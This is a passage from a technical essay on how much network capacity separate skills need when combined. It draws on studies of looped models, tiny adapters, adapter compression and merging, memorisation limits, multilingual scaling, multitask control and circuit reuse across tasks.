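The same problem arises with procedures. If a task uses skill A, then skill B, then A again, and each skill takes 1,000 parameters, an ordinary network may need 3,000 because it stores A twice. A program would need only one copy of each skill and a short instruction to repeat A. A language model can avoid the second copy by writing down an intermediate answer, since every new word starts another pass from the first layer. Looped language models can avoid it without writing anything, because they run the same layers several times before producing an output. This reuse saves parameters but doesn't reduce the number of computing steps.

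*CHASE* (2026) compares looped and ordinary versions of Mamba, a type of language model, on Mano, an artificial task of evaluating nested arithmetic expressions. The looped model ran four layers six times, and the ordinary one ran 24 separate layers once, so both did the same amount of computation. The looped model did better at all three levels of difficulty with a sixth of the layers. The task suits looping because every level of nesting uses the same few arithmetic rules. On the same task, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also found that looped models matched or beat ordinary ones given equal computation and training data.

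Ordinary language models tend to work in stages from their first layers to their last. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that the repeated block in a looped model tends to develop similar stages, which it repeats on each pass.

These results show that one set of layers can be useful at several depths, but not that ordinary networks contain multiple copies of a skill, because none of the three studies counts copies in an ordinary network. The looped models may have performed better because shared layers make a general rule easier to learn, which is how *CHASE* explains its own result.

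Reusing layers helps much less with storing facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares looped language models with ordinary ones that use the same amount of computation but have more parameters. The looped models memorised less and were worse at predicting text, but looping improved reasoning much more than memorisation. A looped model can store a reasoning procedure once and use it at every depth, but each unrelated fact needs its own storage, and the looped model has fewer parameters to store it in.

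## How many bits a skill adds to a language model

A pretrained language model already stores much of what a new skill needs, so researchers can measure how many bits the skill adds to the model. This number is the conditional task complexity, C(T at d | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated it for three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The three tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems; English-to-French translation; and IFEval, which requires text that obeys checkable rules, such as avoiding commas.

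### Program lengths for three tasks

Some of the programs contain a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contain a small training set and train the model on it before answering. The longest contain either new weights for the whole model or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights used alongside the fixed original ones. The programs use the model to compress any text they store, so text to which the model gives a high probability takes few bits. A program's length includes its Python script and stored data or weights, but not the work of finding them, so an adapter can count as short even if it was trained on 395,000 maths problems.

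Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Raising it another 6.2 points, to 78.4 per cent, took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

Most of a 4,000-bit program is code that any task would need. The scripts for prompts and small training sets take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,530 bits of the GSM8K program for anything about maths. Two programs for the same model could share this code. If they share 3,000 bits and each has another 1,000 bits of its own, their joint length is 5,000 bits and the additivity ratio is (5,000 − 4,000) ÷ (8,000 − 4,000) = 0.25, even if the skills have nothing in common.

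The best scores took much longer programs, for which the script hardly matters. These are the results for Olmo3 7B:

| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score from the pretrained model | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program length for the pretrained model's best score | 5 million bits | 25 million bits |

SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score, as long as a complete new set of weights. So the number of bits a skill adds isn't always small, at least among the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

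Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested the models after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits then brought little further gain. Post-training had moved the missing information into the weights, and the model's file stayed the same size because it has a fixed number of parameters. They note that the post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval.

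### The increment and the base

The two best programs for the pretrained Olmo3 7B total 30 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits, so both skills together add about 0.03 per cent to its size.

| Contents of the program | Length |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 112.000 billion bits |
| Model and GSM8K program | 112.005 billion bits |
| Model and IFEval program | 112.025 billion bits |
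| Model and both programs | 112.030 billion bits |

If the IFEval program already contained everything needed for GSM8K, the total in the last row would be 112.025 billion bits. The total is therefore less than 0.005 per cent smaller if the increments overlap completely than if they add. It would take 4,480 separate skills of 25 million bits each to add as many bits as the model itself.

It is tempting to conclude that the hardest skill sets the length. But 112.025 billion bits is not the complexity of following instructions. It is the length of one program that follows instructions and also contains everything else the model learned from 23.7 terabytes of pretraining text. Using these totals as the single lengths gives an additivity ratio of

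(112.030 − 112.025) ÷ (224.030 − 112.025) ≈ 0.00004,

although the increments in this calculation add in full. Attaching the same enormous file to any two programs would have the same effect.

Calculating a meaningful ratio requires knowing the length of the shortest program that performs each skill without the model, and nobody knows those lengths. The model gives only an upper bound of about 112 billion bits for each. If the true length is one billion bits for each skill, the joint length could be one billion or two billion bits, and either would fit easily inside the model. The measurements are therefore compatible with ratios of both 0 and 1.

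We can also take the model as given and ask whether the increments add. If 5 million and 25 million bits are the true minimum lengths and the skills don't conflict, the joint increment is between 25 million and 30 million bits, not counting a short router. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not look for a program that does both tasks. It is also unclear how close their programs are to the shortest. They tried to find shorter ones by combining a small training set with a few trained weights, but could not tell whether they failed because the existing programs were already near the minimum.

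### Tiny adapters

A single small update that improves several test scores comes closer to a joint measurement. The usual adapter, LoRA, changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Their width is the adapter's rank, and even at rank 1 an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 3 million trained numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers with a method called TinyLoRA, which chooses random directions of change in advance and trains only how far to move along each. Many layers can share the same distances.

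Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 numbers, or 208 bits. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different baseline, the GSM8K score rose only from 88.2 to 91.8 per cent, but the same update raised the scores on five other maths tests. The table shows three of the six tests and the average of all six.

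| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training just 13 numbers (208 bits) gave about two thirds of the average gain from retraining every weight, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. If each of the six tests needed its own 208-bit update, they would take 1,248 bits in total. At an additivity ratio of 0, one would expect a single 208-bit update to serve all six.

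However, all six tests are about maths and may measure a single skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and the update changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports a similar explanation. In its experiments, a small adapter learned from a reinforcement-trained model's behaviour on only 100 problems and matched that model's accuracy on two maths tests. A change that makes a model write out its reasoning could help with many tests at once, and we would learn little from this about how the lengths of unrelated skills combine.

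The length also depends on the training method and the base model. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The 208 bits don't include the code that applies the update, so they aren't directly comparable to the 4,358 bits above.

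Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used TinyLoRA on four more varied domains. Their separate adapters for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B had these lengths:

| Domain | Adapter length |
|---|---|
| Maths | 7,726 bits |
| Programming | 3,426 bits |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 3,710 bits |
| Database queries | 7,987 bits |
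| Sum | 22,849 bits |

Each adapter consists of 3,984 numbers rounded to one of five values, so no adapter in this format needs more than about 9,400 bits. If one adapter could match all four scores, the additivity ratio would be at most (9,400 − 7,987) ÷ (22,849 − 7,987), or just under 0.1. Zhu and colleagues did not train a joint adapter, but they tested each adapter on the other three domains. The maths adapter improved performance on all three, by at least 25.9 percentage points on general knowledge. They could not guarantee that the database adapter improved performance on maths.

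These results suggest that the maths adapter contains part of what the general-knowledge adapter adds, so their joint length would be less than the sum of their separate lengths. Some of the shared part may be the answer format, because both domains required the model to put its final answer in a box. Sharing a format would save bits, but it would be little evidence of whether the reasoning overlaps.

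Tiny updates also depend on the model already producing good answers some of the time. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random eight-digit identifiers in training data. Reinforcement learning stored none of them, because the model never guessed one correctly and so never received a reward. Training directly on the answers stored about 60 per cent of the identifiers' bits.

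To test how much an adapter can store, Tan and colleagues trained it on random sequences of 704 bits each, which have nothing in common with one another or with the base model's knowledge. An adapter with 550,000 trained numbers stored about 0.55 million bits from 800 sequences and 1.05 million from 1,600, but only 1.2 million from 3,200 because it was nearly full. The bits needed for unrelated sequences like these add up, and the same should be true of a skill that consists mostly of facts new to the model.

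### Compressing many adapters together

Researchers can measure how much storage a large collection of adapters saves by sharing matrices. In *Compress then Serve*, Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained rank-16 adapters for 1,000 language tasks, all on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then replaced each adapter's pair of matrices with a product UΣV. All the adapters share U and V, while each keeps its own small matrix Σ, whose size is the joint rank.

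Reproducing every adapter exactly requires a joint rank between the largest single rank and the sum of all the ranks. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues point out that random variation in training almost always makes it equal to the sum. But exact copies are unnecessary if only performance matters. For up to 100 adapters, they recommend a joint rank of about half the number of adapters plus 7, which avoids substantial performance loss. For 100 adapters this is 57, compared with a sum of 1,600.

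The joint rank understates the cost, because each adapter also needs its own 57-by-57 matrix. For one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix in the model, the numbers to store are:

| | Calculation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| One original adapter | 2 × 16 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| 100 original adapters | 100 × 131,072 | 13.1 million |
| 100 adapters compressed together | 2 × 57 × 4,096 + 100 × 57² | 792,000 |

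The additivity ratio, measured in stored numbers, is about 0.05. For larger collections, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues group similar adapters and give each group its own U and V. With 25 groups, 1,024 adapters fit in the memory that about 28 would normally need, so the ratio is (28 − 1) ÷ (1,024 − 1) = 0.026. Each adapter adds only 256 numbers per weight matrix, plus a label for its group. This resembles the planner that needs only a short goal for each task.

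The ratios may be low partly because the adapters were larger than their tasks required. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues found that compressing each adapter separately also preserved performance, though joint compression worked better. If rank 1 were enough for every task, 100 separate adapters would take 100 × 2 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers, compared with 792,000 for the joint version. The ratio would then be about 0.97 instead of 0.05.

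A low rank seems to be enough in some cases. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) describes an adapter for eight language tasks that has one part shared by all tasks and a small part for each. Raising the rank available to each task from 4 to 16 changed the average score by only 0.34 points.

Two studies also give evidence that the shared part is real. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues could reconstruct trained adapters more accurately than random matrices of the same size, which they take as a sign of common structure. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) looked for such structure on a larger scale, in collections that included 500 Mistral adapters, 500 image-recognition networks and 50 Llama models. Within each collection, a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the weights. The paper presents this as an empirical finding. It proves that if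 a shared set of directions exists, one can estimate it from enough well-trained models, but it does not prove that such a set must exist.

Even with shared directions, each network needs its own coordinates. If 16 directions describe the columns of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, each network still needs 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers for that matrix. This is far fewer than the original 16.8 million, but the total grows with the number of networks. Variation in the weights is also a poor guide to what a skill requires. In *Compress then Serve*, performance hardly fell when the compressed adapters differed from the originals by about 60 per cent in squared error.

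### Merging adapters

Merging goes further than joint compression by adding the changes from several adapters to a single set of weights, so the number of parameters stays the same however many skills are added. If merging never reduced performance, new skills would take no extra parameters, although the merged weights might still need more bits to describe.

In practice, merging often reduces performance. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), adding four adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength lowered its GSM8K score from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent. Halving the adapters' strength restored it to 70.5 per cent, so most of the loss came from how the adapters were combined. When the set included a defective adapter, the loss at full strength was 21.7 points instead of about 10.5.

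Two adapters can do the same job with incompatible weights, much as two shortest programs for the same job can have nothing in common. A loss after merging therefore doesn't show that two skills conflict or need separate storage. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to 39 per cent after blending the weights of two adapters for the same task that differed only in the random seed used for training. Adapters from a training method designed to make blending easier kept 79 per cent.

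Training one adapter on all the tasks avoids this problem, because training can find weights that suit every task. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) found that a single ordinary adapter performed about as well as designs with several specialised parts and a similar number of parameters, and that its performance on many tasks kept improving as its rank rose. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar result with robots, where success on four jointly trained tasks increased with rank but varied widely between tasks. Single-task adapters also needed high ranks for full performance, so the need for a larger joint adapter doesn't by itself show that the tasks' requirements add up.

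Another solution is to keep the adapters separate and add a router. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that combines adapters for each input, giving almost no weight to those that seem irrelevant. Its tests showed little sign of destructive interference. But the system has to store every adapter in full, so without joint compression the number of stored parameters is the sum across all adapters. At the other extreme, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues merged all the adapters in a collection into a single adapter of the original size, and performance fell sharply. Their joint compression worked at sizes between that of a single adapter and that of the full collection.

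## Experiments that add skills and measure the capacity needed

An adapter adds a skill to a model that already contains most of what the skill requires. Other experiments avoid this by training networks of several sizes from scratch on increasing numbers of skills. They can measure how many parameters a network needs to maintain its performance as the number of skills, K, grows. If the required parameter count is proportional to K^e, then e is the growth exponent. An exponent of 0 means that extra skills need no extra parameters, as when the hardest skill sets the size. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of skills doubles the parameters needed.

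If all the skills are equally hard and the same exponent holds from one skill upwards, the additivity ratio is

(K^e − 1) ÷ (K − 1).

For e = 0.5, this is 0.41 for two skills and 0.09 for 100.

When the exponent changes with K, it can give a very different impression from the additivity ratio. The planner that takes 10,000 bits plus 50 bits per goal grows from 15,000 to 20,000 bits between 100 and 200 tasks, an exponent of 0.42, and from 60,000 to 110,000 bits between 1,000 and 2,000 tasks, an exponent of 0.87. The exponent approaches 1 because the list of goals eventually makes up most of the program, yet the additivity ratio falls towards 0.05. An exponent near 1 therefore shows that skills share nothing only if each new skill also adds as many bits as it would need alone.

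### Independent facts

The model sizes needed to store unrelated facts should add up, because the facts' description lengths do. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained language models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of the GPT-2 design stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth, width or the number of people.

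Given the number of options for each attribute, one person's details take about 48 bits, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, each additional person needs about 24 more parameters, so the growth exponent is 1. The place of work adds almost nothing to this total. It is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so a model can store the cities of the 263 employers once and use them for everyone.

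*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models could store of random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. An 85-fold increase in parameters, from 80,400 to 6.86 million, raised the amount a model could store 80-fold, from 339,000 to 27.1 million bits. The parameters needed therefore grew almost in proportion to the bits stored, with an exponent of log 85 ÷ log 80, or 1.01.

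The number of bits per parameter varies between experiments:

| Source | Material and conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test on random data and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, but storage again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes another study that found linear growth and estimated that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

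These figures also show that parameter counts are a poor measure of description length. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each parameter to 8 bits without losing any facts, and the rounded file still took up about four times as many bits as the facts it stored. Rounding to 4 bits halved the file but left only 0.7 bits of facts per parameter. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, going from 16 to 32 bits per parameter doubled the file but raised its capacity by only 9 per cent.

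The number of bits stored per parameter doesn't affect the growth exponent if it stays constant, but training conditions can change it as skills are added. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. After 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Adding skills without enough training on each can therefore make them seem to need more parameters than they do.

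A model may also need to store some facts twice. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained models on questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?". When the models had to answer directly, their capacity grew with size as if they had to learn each fact twice, but when they wrote out the intermediate step first, it grew as if they had to learn each fact only once. This supports the idea that a network needs a second copy of a fact to use it at two depths in a single pass. The evidence is indirect, though, and Johnston and colleagues could not confirm this explanation by examining the networks' internal activity.

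### Languages

Languages have more in common than invented biographies, but each also has its own words. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how these two facts balance out. They trained models of 11 sizes, from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on 12 mixtures of between 4 and 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language. They fitted the results to a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in a given language:

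loss = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters, K the number of languages and D the amount of training text in the given language. The other symbols are constants. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, which means that additional languages use up some of the model's capacity. They also found ψ = −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because training on the other languages helps.

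From this formula they calculated the cheapest way to add languages without increasing the loss:

| | Twice as many languages | Four times as many | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 1.18 | × 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Total training text | × 1.66 | × 2.74 | 0.73 |
| Text per language | × 0.83 | × 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Training computation | × 1.96 | × 3.84 | 0.97 |

The exponent for parameters is much closer to 0 than to 1. If it holds from one language upwards, a model for 50 languages needs about 2.6 times as many parameters as a model for one, and the additivity ratio is (2.6 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1) = 0.03. Training computation, however, nearly adds up across languages. The exponent for parameters probably can't stay this low as more and more languages are added, because each new vocabulary takes some space. Like the planner's list of goals, the vocabularies would eventually make up most of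 the model.

The exponent of 0.24 also depends on how much text each language gets. Doubling the number of languages while keeping the text per language constant doubles the total text, instead of multiplying it by 1.66. At the combination of model size and text that needs the least compute, 1 per cent more text can replace about 1 per cent of the parameters, so this extra 20 per cent of text offsets nearly all of the 18 per cent increase in parameters. By the same formula, the exponent for parameters is then about 0.

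The results of one large experiment agree with this calculation. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) increased the number of languages in a 3-billion-parameter model from 25 to 400 while keeping the amount of English text constant. The model's English did not get worse, and its other languages did not necessarily get worse either if their amount of text also stayed the same.

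Two studies of other kinds of model found a clearer drop in performance when languages were added. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered scores for the original four on all five benchmarks, although the text and computation for each language stayed the same. A larger model more than recovered the loss, so the exponent was above 0, but one larger model isn't enough to estimate it. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) used a model of fixed size to convert informal spelling into standard spelling in up to 12 languages. Performance fell by about 52 per cent from its peak when the total training data stayed fixed, and still fell by about 40 per cent when the data grew with the number of languages.

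A theoretical result also favours slow growth. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) studies the embedding space, where a model represents pieces of text as points, and proves that its capacity needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to preserve the right structure. But the theorem covers only the space itself, and a model also needs parameters to place each language's words in it. In the paper's experiments, the quality of the space still declined as the number of languages grew.

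*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) gives a more direct way to convert interference into an additivity ratio. For each language pair in a shared translation model, it calculates an effective number of parameters, which is the size of a model for that pair alone that would reach the same loss. For example, two pairs might share a model of 100 million parameters and each reach the loss of a separate model of 70 million. The separate models would total 140 million parameters, so the ratio would be (100 − 70) ÷ (140 − 70) = 0.43.

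### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also trained models of 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages. They compared how much text a bilingual model and a monolingual model needed to predict one of the languages equally well. Half of the bilingual model's text was in the other language, so it would need twice as much text in total if that language neither helped nor hindered. They scored such a pair 0, and gave a positive score to pairs where the bilingual model needed less than twice as much.

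Related languages helped each other most. Examples include Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 of the scores behind these findings directly and predicted the rest from a different set of training runs.

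The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't. A score of −0.23 means the bilingual model needed 2.23 times as much text as the monolingual one, so even languages with the same script interfered slightly on average. The scores reflect both help between languages and competition for a fixed number of parameters, and they improved in larger models. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps mainly because the languages can use the same word fragments. That might explain why the pixel models, which don't divide text into fragments, lost as much from new languages in a familiar script as from languages in new scripts.

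Help often went in only one direction. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A. The scores measure how much one language speeds up learning of the other, which depends both on how much the languages share and on how quickly a network finds the shared patterns. They can't measure how many bits two languages share, because mutual information is symmetric.

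The loss for a language seems to depend partly on which other languages the model is trained on. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for loss and tested it on language mixtures that they had not used to fit it. The formula explained 82 per cent of the variation in loss when it included the effects of specific partner languages, and 66 per cent when it didn't. This counts against the simpler formula proposed in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, in which the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the training text.

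### Control tasks

Studies of robots and games have not found a stable exponent. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on recorded behaviour from up to 160 simulated control tasks. The table shows average scores for two sizes of an ordinary network and for one with separate specialised parts, called experts.

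| Network | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.47 million parameters | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary, 173.3 million parameters | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| With experts, 48, 98 and 174 million parameters | 89.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |

The large ordinary network did worse on 80 tasks than the small one did on 10. If eight times as many tasks need more than 118 times as many parameters, the growth exponent is above log 118 ÷ log 8, or 2.3. Even that may be too low, because the ordinary network stopped improving at about 20 million parameters.

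But the tasks can't require such growth. Eight small networks, each trained on ten of the 80 tasks, would have 11.8 million parameters in total. Their average score should be about 82, since Kong and colleagues tested the small network on various sets of ten tasks. The combined policy would also need a router to choose among them, but the input already includes a short sample of behaviour that identifies the task. The combined policy would therefore outperform the large network with about a fifteenth of the parameters.

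Kong and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting updates during training, where a change that improves one task makes another worse. Their design first trains a shared network on all tasks, then trains each expert on a small group of tasks, and finally trains a router. It scored 77.9 in one set of tests on 160 tasks, but 71.9 when they trained all its parts together. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so the difference came from the training procedure.

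McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found that larger ordinary networks performed better on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, with diminishing returns. These networks matched or beat more elaborate designs with the same number of parameters. Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future rewards during training. On ten tasks, shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 neurons to 200 removed about 96 per cent of the connections between its hidden layers but hardly affected performance, as long as the critic stayed large. Shrinking the critic instead substantially reduced performance. The finished policy uses only the actor, so most of the capacity in this experiment was needed to learn the skills, not to perform them.

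McLean and colleagues compared how many neurons stayed idle in networks trained on 10, 25 and 50 tasks, but they did not estimate a growth exponent. With 10 tasks, larger networks had a larger share of idle neurons. With 50 tasks, almost no neurons were idle at any network size. Training on more tasks evidently uses more of the network, but a smaller network might still have been enough.

How much a larger network helps also depends on the training method. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for training a single agent on up to 200 control tasks. One improved steadily as the network grew, while the other gained much less. The two methods would therefore give different estimates of the capacity the same tasks need.

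Counting tasks can also be misleading, because two tasks may differ very little. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained an agent on games in simulated worlds. When every game took place in an empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. With many different layouts, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters. The researchers added 5,000 starting positions for objects in the empty room, so the number of tasks alone does not explain the difference. The exponent for a set of tasks therefore depends on how much each new task differs from the earlier ones.

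Adding tasks can improve performance on the original ones. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trained agents to control a humanoid robot on one, four or nine tasks with the same total amount of practice. Average performance rose with the number of tasks, which shows that practice on one task helped with others. The experiment didn't measure the smallest network that could perform all nine.

### Missed solutions and misleading averages

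An experiment on simple arithmetic shows that training can miss the smallest adequate network. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) trained small language models on sets of three numbers. Models that learned only to add the numbers needed significantly more parameters than models that also learned to find the largest and the middle number. Yet any network that performs all three operations also performs addition, so the smallest network for addition can't be larger than the smallest network for all three. Suppose addition alone needed 40,000 parameters, the other two operations needed 10,000 each, and all three together needed 20,000. The additivity ratio would be (20,000 − 40,000) ÷ (60,000 − 40,000) = −1, which is impossible for true minimum sizes.

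Johnston and colleagues found a similar problem with questions that combine two facts. On some datasets, very small models memorised the answer to each question separately, even though learning the facts and combining them would have worked better. Training can also leave a network with far more connections than it needs. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies in which networks with many connections removed matched or outperformed full ones.

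All these sizes are therefore upper bounds. This means the growth exponent, like the additivity ratio, can be too high, as in Kong and colleagues' experiment, or too low, as with addition.

Average scores cause a different error, because they can stay level while some skills get worse. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compared one agent that played 26 Atari games with 26 agents that each specialised in one game. The single agent had a higher mean score but a lower median, so large gains on some games must have raised the mean. If 25 skills each gain two points and one loses 50, the average doesn't change. But if that one skill is then below its required score, the network no longer meets all 26 requirements, so its size is not an upper bound on the size the skills need together.

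## Whether trained networks reuse components across skills

Researchers can look for sharing inside one trained network, instead of training networks of several sizes, by finding which components each skill uses. A circuit is a subset of a network's components causally responsible for a behaviour. If the circuits for two skills overlap heavily, the network may be storing something once that two separate networks would each have to store.

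### How to find a circuit

Most circuit studies concern transformers, the usual design for language models. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and an MLP block, which contains thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so researchers can change one component's output and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

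Suppose a model is given "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a ring to" and should continue with "Anna". To test whether an attention head matters for this task, researchers run the model on an altered sentence in which Anna gives the ring. They then rerun the original sentence but replace the head's output with its output from the altered one. If "Anna" becomes much less likely, the head matters. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons this way would take too many runs, so faster methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

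The next step is ablation, which switches components off by setting their outputs to zero or to an average value. A circuit is sufficient if the model keeps the skill when everything outside the circuit is off, and necessary if the model loses the skill when the circuit is off. Switching off any large group of components does some damage, so a fair test of necessity compares the result with that of switching off a random group of the same size.

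The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index J, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of n components each have 2n ÷ (1 + J) components between them. If we count components instead of bits, the additivity ratio is therefore

(1 − J) ÷ (1 + J).

It is 1 for separate circuits, 0 for identical ones and 0.33 when J is 0.5. This conversion assumes that each circuit is the smallest network for its skill and that two skills using the same component need the same information from it, but either assumption can be false.

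### Evidence for reuse

The best-known case of overlap is in GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that look unrelated. One is the name task in the example above. The other describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy a word from the prompt into the answer. They differ in the middle, where the name circuit has inhibition heads that steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit has heads that gather the content of the question and point the mover heads towards the right object. The circuits share 25 of their 32 heads (78 per cent), with four belonging only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. The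 additivity ratio, counted in heads, is (32 − 29) ÷ (57 − 29) = 0.11.

An intervention gives stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap does. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of directing it at the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. So part of the name circuit works as a general mechanism for choosing among words in the prompt.

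The 78 per cent figure covers only attention heads, because the method did not trace effects through individual MLP blocks. Not all circuits overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that an earlier study's circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in the smaller GPT-2.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) looked for circuits made up of individual neuron outputs. They trained a network of 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, which corresponds to additivity ratios of about 0.67 to 0.54 for circuits of equal size. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42. Some overlap would arise by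 chance, since two random selections the size of the largest circuit, which used 39 per cent of the neuron outputs, would have an index of 0.24. Smaller random selections would have a lower index.

The circuit for copying was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the other circuits. The circuit for writing a string twice could copy a string with 90 per cent accuracy, but the copying circuit couldn't write one twice, as one would expect if the harder skill contained the easier one.

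Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every component that belonged to either. Neither the circuit for writing a string twice nor the one for reversing could repeat just the last symbol, but together they did so with 78 per cent accuracy. Other combinations did worse than one of their parts. The reversing circuit reversed strings with 96 per cent accuracy on its own, but only 45 per cent when combined with the swapping circuit. Combining two circuits therefore doesn't always preserve both skills, so counting their components doesn't give a reliable upper bound on the size of a joint network.

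### Shared dynamics in recurrent networks

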